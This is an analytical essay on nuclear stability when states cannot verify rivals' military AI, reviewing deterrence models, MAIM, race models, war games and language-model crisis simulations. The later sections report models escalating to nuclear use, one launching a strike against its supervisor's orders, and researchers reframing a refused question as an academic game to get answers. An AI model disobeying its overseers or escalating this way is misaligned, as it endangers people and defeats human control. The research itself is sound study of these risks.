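Fearon doubts that an advantage in striking first is often large enough to cause a war by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about this advantage, he finds none who concluded that it made war inevitable. He thinks such advantages more often reduce the number of settlements both sides can accept, which makes other problems harder to solve. For nuclear powers, the costs of war on the right side of the inequality are also enormous, unless the attacker expects to destroy nearly all the weapons the other side could use to retaliate.

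That expectation is hard to justify against a large force. If an attack had a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each launcher, independently of the others, it would destroy all of a force of 10 about 60 per cent of the time. It would destroy all of a force of 100 only about 0.6 per cent of the time, and on average five launchers would survive. But the launchers may all use the same camouflage, so software that can detect a launcher under one net may be able to detect them all. One new kind of decoy might also save the whole force. These shared weaknesses make the result harder for both sides to predict.

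Horowitz also points out that after finding a launcher, the attacker has to pass its position to a missile or aircraft, and the launcher can move before the weapon arrives. To attack the whole force, the attacker would have to do this for every launcher at once across a large country. Underwater, small drones have limited power and can send little information, and watching even the known routes would take a very large number of sensors. Better software alone would not solve these problems.

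Chernavskikh and Palayer, in a 2025 paper for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, expect large and varied nuclear arsenals to remain relatively secure in the near term. They worry more about smaller forces, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan. They think China's nuclear build-up is probably due in part to concern about advanced American conventional weapons, which they expect to become more autonomous. Building more missiles is a fairly slow response, but a frightened government could also keep its missiles ready to launch within minutes, which would leave less time to discover a false alarm.

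According to Chernavskikh and Palayer, Ukraine used AI-enabled drones several times against Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of 2024 lists drones among the aerospace attacks that might lead it to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not use nuclear weapons after those strikes, which suggests that damage to part of a nuclear force need not cause panic. But the strikes left most of Russia's nuclear forces intact, so its response is weak evidence of how a smaller nuclear power would react.

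A state could also misread an attack because conventional and nuclear forces share equipment. The United States uses the same satellites to detect nuclear and non-nuclear missile attacks. An AI-assisted cyberattack meant to blind them in a conventional war could look like preparation for a nuclear strike, and the United States would have no quick way to find out what the software was designed to do.

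### Automation the rival does not know about

A government may also hand decisions to machines without telling its rivals. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter in case an American strike killed its leaders before they could order retaliation. According to most of the accounts Horowitz summarises, if the system detected a nuclear attack, it would notify the General Staff and wait for a reply. If none came, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire communication rockets to transmit the order to strike the United States.

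Specialists still disagree about how Perimeter functioned and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. If local commanders were free to conclude that the system had made a mistake, Perimeter was mainly a way of delegating authority, but if they were expected to obey the rockets' signal without question, a machine had in effect made the decision. An American analyst could not have determined which was true from a photograph of the rockets.

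A secret automated retaliation system, such as the Soviet Union's Perimeter, could make a rival more likely to miscalculate even if it makes its owner more patient. An American president who believed that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation might have ordered a strike that was certain to bring it. Soviet leaders who trusted Perimeter had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, since retaliation would follow even if they waited and died. That benefit did not depend on the Americans knowing about the system.

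It could also go wrong without any attack. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, judged the warning to be false and reported a malfunction. Neither Oko nor Perimeter used machine learning. Horowitz warns that an AI version would have to learn from simulated attacks, because there have been hardly any real ones. Its owner might also trust it enough to remove the watch officers, or the officers might trust it too much to question a warning as Petrov did.

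The rival's ignorance would add to this danger. Armies often hold exercises or test missiles during periods of tension, and they expect someone on the other side to notice if a warning makes no sense. A government that did not know its rival had replaced that person with software might go ahead with an exercise it might otherwise have postponed or announced in advance.

Faster conventional warfare could also give governments a reason to automate. Horowitz describes a state that fears losing a war so quickly that its leaders will have no time to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It might give officers advance authority to launch them, or plan to launch as soon as a warning arrives. Rivals might not learn of either arrangement until it was too late.

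Few governments are likely to let software launch nuclear weapons, because leaders want to keep control of escalation and armed forces want weapons that operate as commanded. Just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have said explicitly that they intend to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear use, according to Chernavskikh and Palayer, but other states cannot verify these statements. Russia has also announced Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo that might wait near an enemy's coast for years, and outsiders disagree about whether it exists and how close it is to deployment.

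### Sabotaging a programme that outsiders cannot assess

A government that cannot judge a rival's AI programme may attack it before it succeeds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, try to turn the threat of such attacks into a form of deterrence, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They are concerned with superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The first state to have it might be able to design weapons no rival could resist.

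Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states watch each other's most advanced AI projects. If one state seems to be making a bid for dominance, its rivals sabotage the project, starting with milder measures and escalating if necessary to cyberattacks on data centres or even missile strikes. Because every state expects this, none of them attempts such a bid. Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM involves acting before a rival gains its advantage rather than retaliating afterwards. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development.

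Fearon's model of preventive war helps to explain the temptation. Suppose A would win a war with probability p₁ this year, and with probability p₂ from next year on, once its AI is ready. If B values next year's gains at δ times this year's, and war would cost it c, B attacks now when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, permanent possession of the disputed territory is worth ten times one year's possession. If A's chance of winning is about to rise from 50 to 60 per cent, B attacks unless the harm it would suffer from fighting is equal to at least four years' possession. Sabotage would normally do B much less harm than a war, so B might act sooner.

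Both sides in this model are fully informed, and B attacks because A cannot bind itself not to exploit its future strength. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that, before one state develops superintelligence, this problem adds even more to the risk of war than private information does. If that is right, better monitoring could help B decide when to attack without giving it a reason to refrain. An enforceable limit on A's programme would help, as would A's agreement to share some of its new strength, which Fearon notes a rising state may have good reason to offer.

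A state that knows little about a rival's AI programme may attack at the wrong time or attack a harmless project. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold suggests that Washington might mistake a Chinese stockpile of advanced chips, meant for a national cloud-computing service, for a bid for superintelligence. He also describes the opposite mistake, in which American intelligence misses a powerful new model design and does nothing.

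Arnold doubts, for four reasons, that governments can watch a rival's progress well enough. Chips and data centres are an incomplete guide, because better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 surprised senior American officials. Progress may also come too suddenly for spies to report it in time. The work may be spread across many laboratories and sites. And the spying that MAIM requires could itself cause a crisis, since a state can use what it learns to speed up its own programme.

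Even fairly good intelligence would produce many false alarms. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in any year that the rival is making a bid for dominance, and that an intelligence service detects 90 per cent of real bids but also raises the alarm in 10 per cent of years without one. Only about a third of its alarms would be correct. A government that thought missing a real bid was nine times as bad as sabotaging a harmless project would still be rational to act on an alarm, because it would only need to be more than 10 per cent sure that the bid was real. About two-thirds of the projects it sabotaged would therefore be harmless.

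Fear of being attacked can also add to the pressure to attack first. Arnold imagines each government reasoning that it should strike first because its rival will attack if the rival believes the government is close to a breakthrough. The two sides could then fight over a breakthrough that neither had made.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are dangers of any race to superintelligence. Without MAIM, states would still have poor information and be tempted by sabotage, but they would have no agreed ways to limit it. They propose that governments discuss which activities would be unacceptable, begin with mild interference, and gradually introduce verification. Their main candidate for a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without humans. They note that, in most projections, this would take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that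 the data centres involved are too large and hot to hide easily underground.

Other critics question whether the threat would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND argue that a state gains little by giving in, since it loses about as much by stopping its programme as by having a rival destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still force a determined state to spend money on protecting its data centres, and might lead it to choose less dangerous methods.

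Their reply to Arnold is only partly convincing. A race would be dangerous even without MAIM, but under MAIM governments would prepare for sabotage and treat it as legitimate, which makes it easier to act on a weak alarm. Starting with mild interference limits the damage from each mistake, but governments would also want less evidence before interfering, so there could be more mistakes. It is still unclear whether MAIM would prevent more dangerous projects than it would cause needless attacks.

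### Could ignorance make governments more careful?

In the bargaining example, A gambled because war would do it little damage. If war did each side damage equal to 0.4 of the territory's value rather than 0.1, A would gamble only when q was below 0.2. At q = 0.3, it would make the generous offer and avoid war. Among nuclear powers, whose wars could be far more destructive, uncertainty about a rival's AI may often lead to concessions rather than fighting.

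Uncertainty about one's own prospects may have a similar effect. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states deciding whether to race for superintelligence or pause. It suggests that certainty about what the technology requires might encourage a confident front-runner to race. When the requirements are uncertain, neither side can be sure of winning. A general who doubts that new software can find every missile launcher has a similar reason to hold back.

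Full information prevented war in the bargaining example, but partial information can make war more or less likely. Suppose A receives an intelligence report on B's AI that is right 80 per cent of the time. If q was 0.3 beforehand, the report reduces the chance of war from 30 per cent to 6 per cent, because A now gambles only when the report indicates that the AI does not work. If q was 0.6, A would have made the generous offer without the report. With it, A sometimes gambles because the report wrongly indicates that the AI does not work, and the chance of war rises from zero to 12 per cent.

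AI can also give a government better information about an attack. Horowitz notes that recognising a missile launch faster could give leaders more time to think, making a hasty response to a false warning less likely. This works only if the software is reliable and its users know how far to trust it.

### Does it help to know how far ahead a rival is?

Two mathematical models of technology races reach different conclusions about whether states should know each other's progress. In both, the danger is that the winner neglects safety and causes a disaster that harms everyone. Neither model includes war, but they are indirectly relevant to a crisis because a state that hurries is more likely to enter one with AI that malfunctions.

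*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build AI. Each team is given a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing to a rival, and at an enmity of 1 the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

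Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for a race between two teams:

| | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (1), capability matters a lot (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity (0.5), capability matters less (μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is safest in both rows, because a team that does not know where it stands has less reason to think that cutting corners will win the race. When both teams know each other's capabilities as well as their own, a team with a big lead can be careful and still win, but two evenly matched teams sacrifice safety to get ahead. Secrecy between the teams is safer than openness in the first row but less safe in the second.

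Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their model, state 1's chance of winning depends on the two scores, k₁ and k₂:

P(state 1 wins) = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning when m is 6, and more than 99 per cent when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the earlier one, in which the highest score always wins.

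With enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer, because two closely matched states gain too little from cutting corners. The papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Armstrong and colleagues examined the extreme case in which even the smallest lead decides the race. Nobody knows how decisive a small lead in military AI would be, and this may differ between drones and superintelligence.

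Both papers find that not knowing a rival's capabilities is safest only when states do not know their own either. This should not reassure a government that has not tested its weapons, because a state in the models knows exactly how much safety it has given up, even though it is unsure how good it is at research.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also use historical cases, including the American missile build-up during the Cold War, which they blame on poor information. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles, compared with its own 40. But the American force grew to more than 1,000 by 1965, after this discovery, so the earlier mistake cannot fully explain the build-up.

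Other cases suggest that secrecy can limit racing. The United States gave its satellite programme new urgency only after the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its neighbours. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because they were hand-picked and there was no direct way to measure how decisive each race was.

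### How secure states and frightened states use AI

Horowitz argues that states' confidence in their second-strike capability will largely determine how dangerously they use AI. A government that is sure it could retaliate has little to gain from an unreliable system that reacts a few minutes faster, but one that fears losing its weapons or its leaders in a surprise attack may accept the risk. He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would be more tempted by automation than the United States.

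He combines this with three stages in the life of a new technology. Early on, people expect too much of it and overlook its errors. In 2003, for example, American Patriot missile crews trusted a faulty identification and fired on friendly aircraft. After disappointments and accidents, people may trust the technology too little even as it improves. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loaders. With experience, people's expectations come to match what the technology can do.

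A frightened government in the first stage is the most dangerous case, because it has a strong reason to automate and little idea of how often the system will fail. A secure government at the same stage can wait, although it may later reject a warning system that would have helped it recognise a false alarm. Horowitz adds that autocratic leaders may want AI because they do not trust their soldiers to obey.

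If the United States developed software that seemed able to find another country's missiles, that country might fear losing its ability to retaliate and secretly automate its launch decisions. This could happen even if the US software did not work. The United States would then face a less predictable opponent, and might not know it.

A large arsenal did not give Soviet leaders complete confidence. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons when it developed Perimeter, but its leaders feared that nobody would survive to give the order to launch them. Russia still has one of the two largest arsenals, yet it has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons than the United States has. Horowitz suggests that Russia depends more on its nuclear weapons because it considers its conventional forces inferior.

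That explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. If analysts infer a government's lack of confidence from its decision to automate, the theory can never be proved wrong. A fair test would need evidence of how secure leaders felt before they chose their AI systems, such as internal assessments of whether their missiles would survive an attack. Those assessments are among nuclear powers' most closely guarded documents.

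## What do war games and experiments show?

A pair of war games from early 2023 is the most direct test of whether ignorance of a rival's AI makes a crisis more dangerous. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, recruited 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security and randomly divided them into two groups. Both groups knew that their nuclear-armed rival used AI. One group was told how the rival's AI compared with its own, and the other was told that this was unknown. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports the results.

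The players advised Green State, whose ally Orange State had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had a nuclear second-strike capability. In the first round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, economic, military and information measures, graded from 1 (mild) to 6 (severe). In the second round, Purple fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange State, killing four of Green's military advisers. In the third, Purple attacked Green's early-warning radars, bomber bases and ports with conventional weapons and threatened to use nuclear weapons. Unknown to the players, CSIS had written all of Purple's moves in advance, so Purple escalated whatever they did.

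| What CSIS compared | Rival's AI known | Rival's AI unknown | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: types of measure | A mixture | A mixture | No |
| Round 1: severity of measures | 10 choices at level 1; 36% of choices at level 3 | 4 choices at level 1; 60% of choices at level 3 | No, taking all levels together |
| Rounds 2 and 3: part of the rival's military network to attack | Leaned towards decision-making and data processing | Leaned towards weapons | No |
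| Rounds 2 and 3: perceived risk of nuclear escalation | Rose in round 3 | Rose in round 3 | No, in either round |
| Round 3: conventional military response | Limited strikes | More aggressive strikes | Yes |

The players' discussions suggest some reasons. Players who did not know how good Purple's AI was used diplomacy more and wanted more surveillance to find out, though some worried that Purple would respond to the surveillance by deploying forces of its own. In the last round they argued for "escalating to de-escalate", which meant hitting hard to make up for what they did not know. Players in the other group preferred limited strikes, which they hoped would signal to both Purple's leaders and its algorithms that there was still a way out.

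The result in the last round fits the theory that governments take bigger risks when they don't know about a rival's AI, and counts against the hope that not knowing makes them careful. But it is one significant result among at least six comparisons. Even if knowing about the rival's AI had no effect, six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time.

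The first-round gap between 36 and 60 per cent, or 14 choices against 23, is even weaker evidence. A gap that large would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time at any one level of severity, but there were six levels, so the chance of seeing one at some level is as high as 18 per cent. Each player also made several choices, and the players in each group discussed the crisis together, so one persuasive person could have shifted many of the answers.

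The non-significant results do not show that knowledge made no difference, because with 14 or 15 people in each group, a standard test would miss a real difference between 35 and 65 per cent nearly two times in three. The experiment is also too small to support CSIS's conclusion that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. In reaching that conclusion, CSIS treats the first round as evidence that AI is not inherently escalatory. Its other main conclusion, that gaps in intelligence about a rival's algorithms increase the risk of escalation once conventional fighting has begun, is a reasonable hypothesis to take from the third round. CSIS calls for more players, including more from outside the United States, and for games with more levels of AI capability.

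The design has two problems that more players would not fix. CSIS describes the known AI capabilities as balanced, so the first group learned both how good Purple's AI was and that it was no better than their own. The second group may have struck harder because they feared Purple was ahead, not because they were uncertain. Purple also followed a script, so the game could not show whether probing would have calmed a real opponent, provoked it or revealed something useful about its AI.

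### Other experiments with human players

In a later survey experiment, reported in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked British members of parliament and members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to Estonia's aid. The researchers varied whether Russia had automated the threat. Respondents found the automated threat more credible and were more willing to back down. A threat to start a nuclear war is normally hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. Automation makes it more believable by removing Russian leaders' chance to change their minds.

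The respondents were told that the threat was automated. A real British government would have to decide whether to believe it, and Russia would have a strong reason to pretend that it was. The experiment therefore shows that beliefs about a rival's software could matter a great deal in a crisis, but not how governments would form those beliefs without being able to check. The respondents also faced no consequences for their answers about whether they would back down.

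The largest relevant war game is about cyberattacks rather than AI. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, used 580 players to test whether uncertainty about new technology leads to early attacks or to restraint, and whether certainty leads to aggressive attacks on the other side's nuclear forces. Players who feared cyber weaknesses in their own nuclear systems had no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Players who were overconfident about their own cyber weapons posed the greater danger, because they attacked the rival's nuclear forces more aggressively. Weaknesses in their own nuclear systems also encouraged some players to hand launch authority to subordinates or machines.

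If AI works in the same way, a government's false confidence in its own software may be more dangerous than its ignorance of a rival's. But the comparison with cyber weapons is imperfect, because one usually depends on a flaw that the victim can repair once it knows about it, while a targeting system may keep working after the rival learns that it exists.

Jacquelyn Schneider also runs AI war games at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a war game in which 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, advised the American president during a confrontation near Taiwan between an aircraft carrier group and Chinese militia boats. Each team had a new AI weapon. The researchers told some teams that it was highly accurate and others that it was less accurate, and separately varied how well trained its crew was. In the second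 half, the weapon killed members of the Chinese militia, and the researchers varied whether China then tried to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

China's behaviour had a significant effect on the teams' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not. There were signs that accuracy had some effect, and with 21 teams the researchers could easily have missed a moderate one. The game varied what players knew about their own AI, so it does not show how either side would act if it knew less about the other's AI.

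In a more recent version, some players took the Chinese side. The Vox journalist Joshua Keating took part in late 2025 and described it in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026). The players could switch on an AI system that coordinated the defences of all their ships and had been 95 per cent accurate in tests. Every group insisted that a human approve each shot, even as the crisis grew worse. In the script, the system then malfunctioned and killed American personnel anyway. Keating reports no variation in what players knew about the American side's AI.

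### Language models in simulated crises

In other experiments, language models take the place of the leaders. These test how the models behave, so they do not show what a government does when it cannot assess a rival's AI. They are still relevant because armed forces may use such models to advise commanders, and because the owner, like its rivals, may not know what the models will recommend.

The early studies used models that are now well out of date. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues (summarised by Fujimoto and Benz), five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, acted as national leaders while another model determined the consequences of their decisions. All five escalated to some degree, but peaceful actions were more common, and violent or nuclear actions were rare. In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models, some designed to reason at length before answering. More reasoning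 did not prevent catastrophic choices, and in some runs a model launched a nuclear strike against its supervisor's orders.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models announced an intention and then chose an action from a ladder of 30 options between surrender and all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announced intention.

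At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent of games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that a random accident built into the simulation turned into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

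GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its appearances in games without a deadline and in all of those in games with one. Payne attributes the difference mainly to time pressure but acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the experiment cannot fully separate the two effects.

The rules probably account for much of the escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gained enough territory won. A human trying to win would escalate too. The rules also penalised concessions, which may be why no model made any.

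Games with different rules support this explanation, though only weakly. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson, two analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had AI players run two nuclear powers with a long-running border dispute. The players set their own aims and could describe any move they liked instead of choosing from a menu. They avoided war, even when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when the analysts instructed that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were soon used. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they do not know whether the players' aims or their free choice of moves explains why the results differed from Payne's.

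*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) attributes the escalation to the texts the models were trained on. Cold War strategists wrote much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. A model trained on published texts would learn the exaggeration. This is plausible, but the training texts were presumably much the same whether or not the Livermore analysts gave one side an objective, so they cannot be the whole explanation.

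Panda and Reddie also argue that a game played only by language models provides evidence about language models but little about how people would fight a nuclear war. League and Dawson accept this but think the models are still worth studying, because they expect people and AI to make future decisions together.

### How stable are the models' answers?

The largest of these studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tests models on single decisions instead of whole games. It uses 151 scenarios about nuclear crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model was advising and adding sentences about the danger. They put each prompt five times to each of eight models, collecting about 380,000 answers.

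In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers in which a model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Gemini chose actual nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it was also the most likely to choose no escalation. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. Three models chose nuclear options more often when given sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a nuclear strike.

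These figures look much lower than Payne's, but they are rates per answer, whereas Payne's are rates per game. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions each. If each decision had independently carried a 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 45 per cent of the games would have included it. A low rate per decision can therefore mean a high rate per crisis. The rest of the gap could come from Payne's rules, from differences between the models, or from one side's escalation prompting the other's.

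When researchers gave an AI model the same crisis prompt five times, shuffling the order of the options between runs, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. The order of the options should not affect a considered judgement. Some disagreement is harmless, since the scenarios have no correct answer and two cautious options may be equally sensible. But a commander who asked such a model for advice only once would often not know that asking again might produce a different recommendation.

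The language of the prompt can matter even more. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in a game where one country has nuclear weapons and the other cannot retaliate. The prompt told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and mentioned neither civilians nor ethics. Several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game. Each model made the decision 30 times in each of four languages for each of three situations.

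When its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the sides were level, it launched in 93 per cent of the English runs and 17 per cent of the Japanese ones. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched from the winning position in 53 per cent of runs in English, 13 per cent in Japanese and 100 per cent in French. Other models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

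One of Touchent's follow-up tests is more worrying than the differences between languages. Claude Sonnet's launch rate in the winning position rose from 40 to 93 per cent when the English prompt included an added instruction to write out all its analysis in English. The instruction did not mention war. When the model had to reason in Japanese about the same English prompt, the rate was 37 per cent.

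This further limits what a rival could learn by testing its own copy of a DeepSeek model that the PLA might use. The rival would not know what instructions Chinese officers had given the model, and Touchent's results suggest that even an innocent-looking sentence could change the model's advice. The PLA can at least test the model with the instructions its officers use.

### Models compared with human experts

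Lamparth and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play their Taiwan game 80 times each, simulating teams of human players with the same mix of backgrounds as the experts. The models' choices did not differ significantly from the experts' on 13 of the 21 possible actions for GPT-3.5 and on 8 for GPT-4. These counts overstate the similarity because 21 human teams are too few to reveal small differences.

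Where the models differed from the experts, they tended to escalate more in the first half of the game. GPT-3.5 more often let the AI weapon fire automatically, while GPT-4 tended to use it only for targeting. GPT-3.5 also fired on Chinese vessels more often when its briefing included the president's priorities, although avoiding escalation was one of them. The model may have given more weight to the first two priorities, which were to protect American lives and the carrier group.

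The simulated discussions were poor imitations of the real ones. The imaginary advisers made short statements and seldom disagreed, even when the researchers told the model that they should. Describing all of them as pacifists, or as aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change the outcome. A government that used such a model to predict how a rival's leaders would behave might learn very little about those leaders.

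Both models are now several generations old, so the exact differences probably do not apply to anything an army would buy today. An even smaller comparison, the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), gave one human team and one AI team the same simulated Taiwan crisis in December 2023. With only one team of each kind, the comparison cannot show whether any difference between them came from the use of AI or from ordinary variation between teams.

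### Do people trust the machine too much?

A human who makes the final decision may simply follow the software's recommendation, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article published by the US Army War College, cites the argument that a more reliable system can be more dangerous because its users stop looking for mistakes.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a 2024 study by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, tested how knowledge of AI affects people's reliance on it. In the study, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft, some with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. An officer who has taken a short course on a new decision-support system might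 therefore be more likely to over-rely on it than one with no training.

The participants were members of the public, and nobody's life depended on their answers. Officers have more training, but they work under time pressure and may have to explain afterwards why they ignored the computer. The players in Keating's war game seem more cautious because they all insisted on human approval, but they were setting rules and had time to discuss them. The aircraft study is closer to the later moment when the software has identified a target and someone has to say yes or no. If that person almost always says yes, a rival gains little by verifying a promise of human approval.

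### Which evidence is most relevant?

The table ranks the experiments by how directly they bear on military AI that other states cannot verify. Ranking them by size would give a very different order, because the most direct experiment had 29 players and the least direct kind has produced hundreds of thousands of answers. None of the experiments compared a crisis in which inspectors had confirmed a limit on the rival's AI with one in which they had not, so none tested verification itself.

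| Experiment | Who decided | What the researchers varied | Bearing on unverifiable programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 29 national security professionals | Whether players knew how good the rival's AI was | Direct, but very small, and it mixes uncertainty with fear of being behind |
| Schwartz and Horowitz | British MPs and members of the public | Whether the rival had automated its nuclear threat | Close, but respondents did not have to judge whether the claim was true |
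| Schneider and colleagues | 580 war-game players | Cyber threats to nuclear forces | An analogy from another technology |
| Lamparth and colleagues, human teams | 107 national security experts | The accuracy of the players' own AI weapon, its crew's training and China's response | Mostly about what the owner knows |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 members of the public | Advice from a human or an AI | About the owner's use of its own system |
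| Payne, Jensen and colleagues, Touchent and similar studies | Language models | Opponents, deadlines, countries, wording and language | Indirect; relevant if a state lets such models shape its decisions |

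## What can reduce the danger without verification?

Governments can make some crises less dangerous without inspecting each other's software. Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, notifications and declarations, reduce misunderstanding without limiting forces. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the American research institute CNAS, considers many such measures for military AI. They are most useful against accidents and misread signals, which usually benefit neither side. They can do little for a government that fears its rival's software can find its hidden missiles, because a hotline does not make the missiles harder to find.

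### Promises to keep humans in control

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement addresses both the danger that software will start a nuclear war after a false alarm and rivals' fear that it might.

This promise is narrow because software could still detect the supposed attack, assess it and recommend a response, and a president with a few minutes to decide might have little other information. The Soviet Union could arguably have made the same promise about Perimeter, if local commanders really were free to ignore the rockets' signal.

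Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, suggests in his reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that the two countries also promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command and communications. This would address a different danger, the fear of losing the ability to retaliate. Cyber intrusions are meant to stay secret, but a country that found one would at least know the other had broken its promise.

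A much broader promise followed in 2026, though its terms are unclear. Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

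Neither government has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Under Bessent's wording, an autonomous attack by one drone might not count as "major", and an officer who launches a swarm and then loses contact with it has arguably been "involved".

On the day they met, Trump and Xi also issued a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three leaders repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

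There is almost no evidence that statements like these change what governments do. No nuclear power has announced since 2024 that it allows software to launch its weapons, but most leaders had good reasons to avoid that anyway.

### Declarations on responsible use

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in The Hague in February 2023. States that endorse it say they will use military AI lawfully and within a responsible human chain of command. It also calls for testing systems throughout their service and being able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. These measures address the danger of an accident with a poorly tested weapon. Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* reports that 47 states had endorsed the declaration by November 2023. China and Russia were not among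 them. The declaration is not legally binding, and the November version dropped an earlier passage on human control of nuclear weapons.

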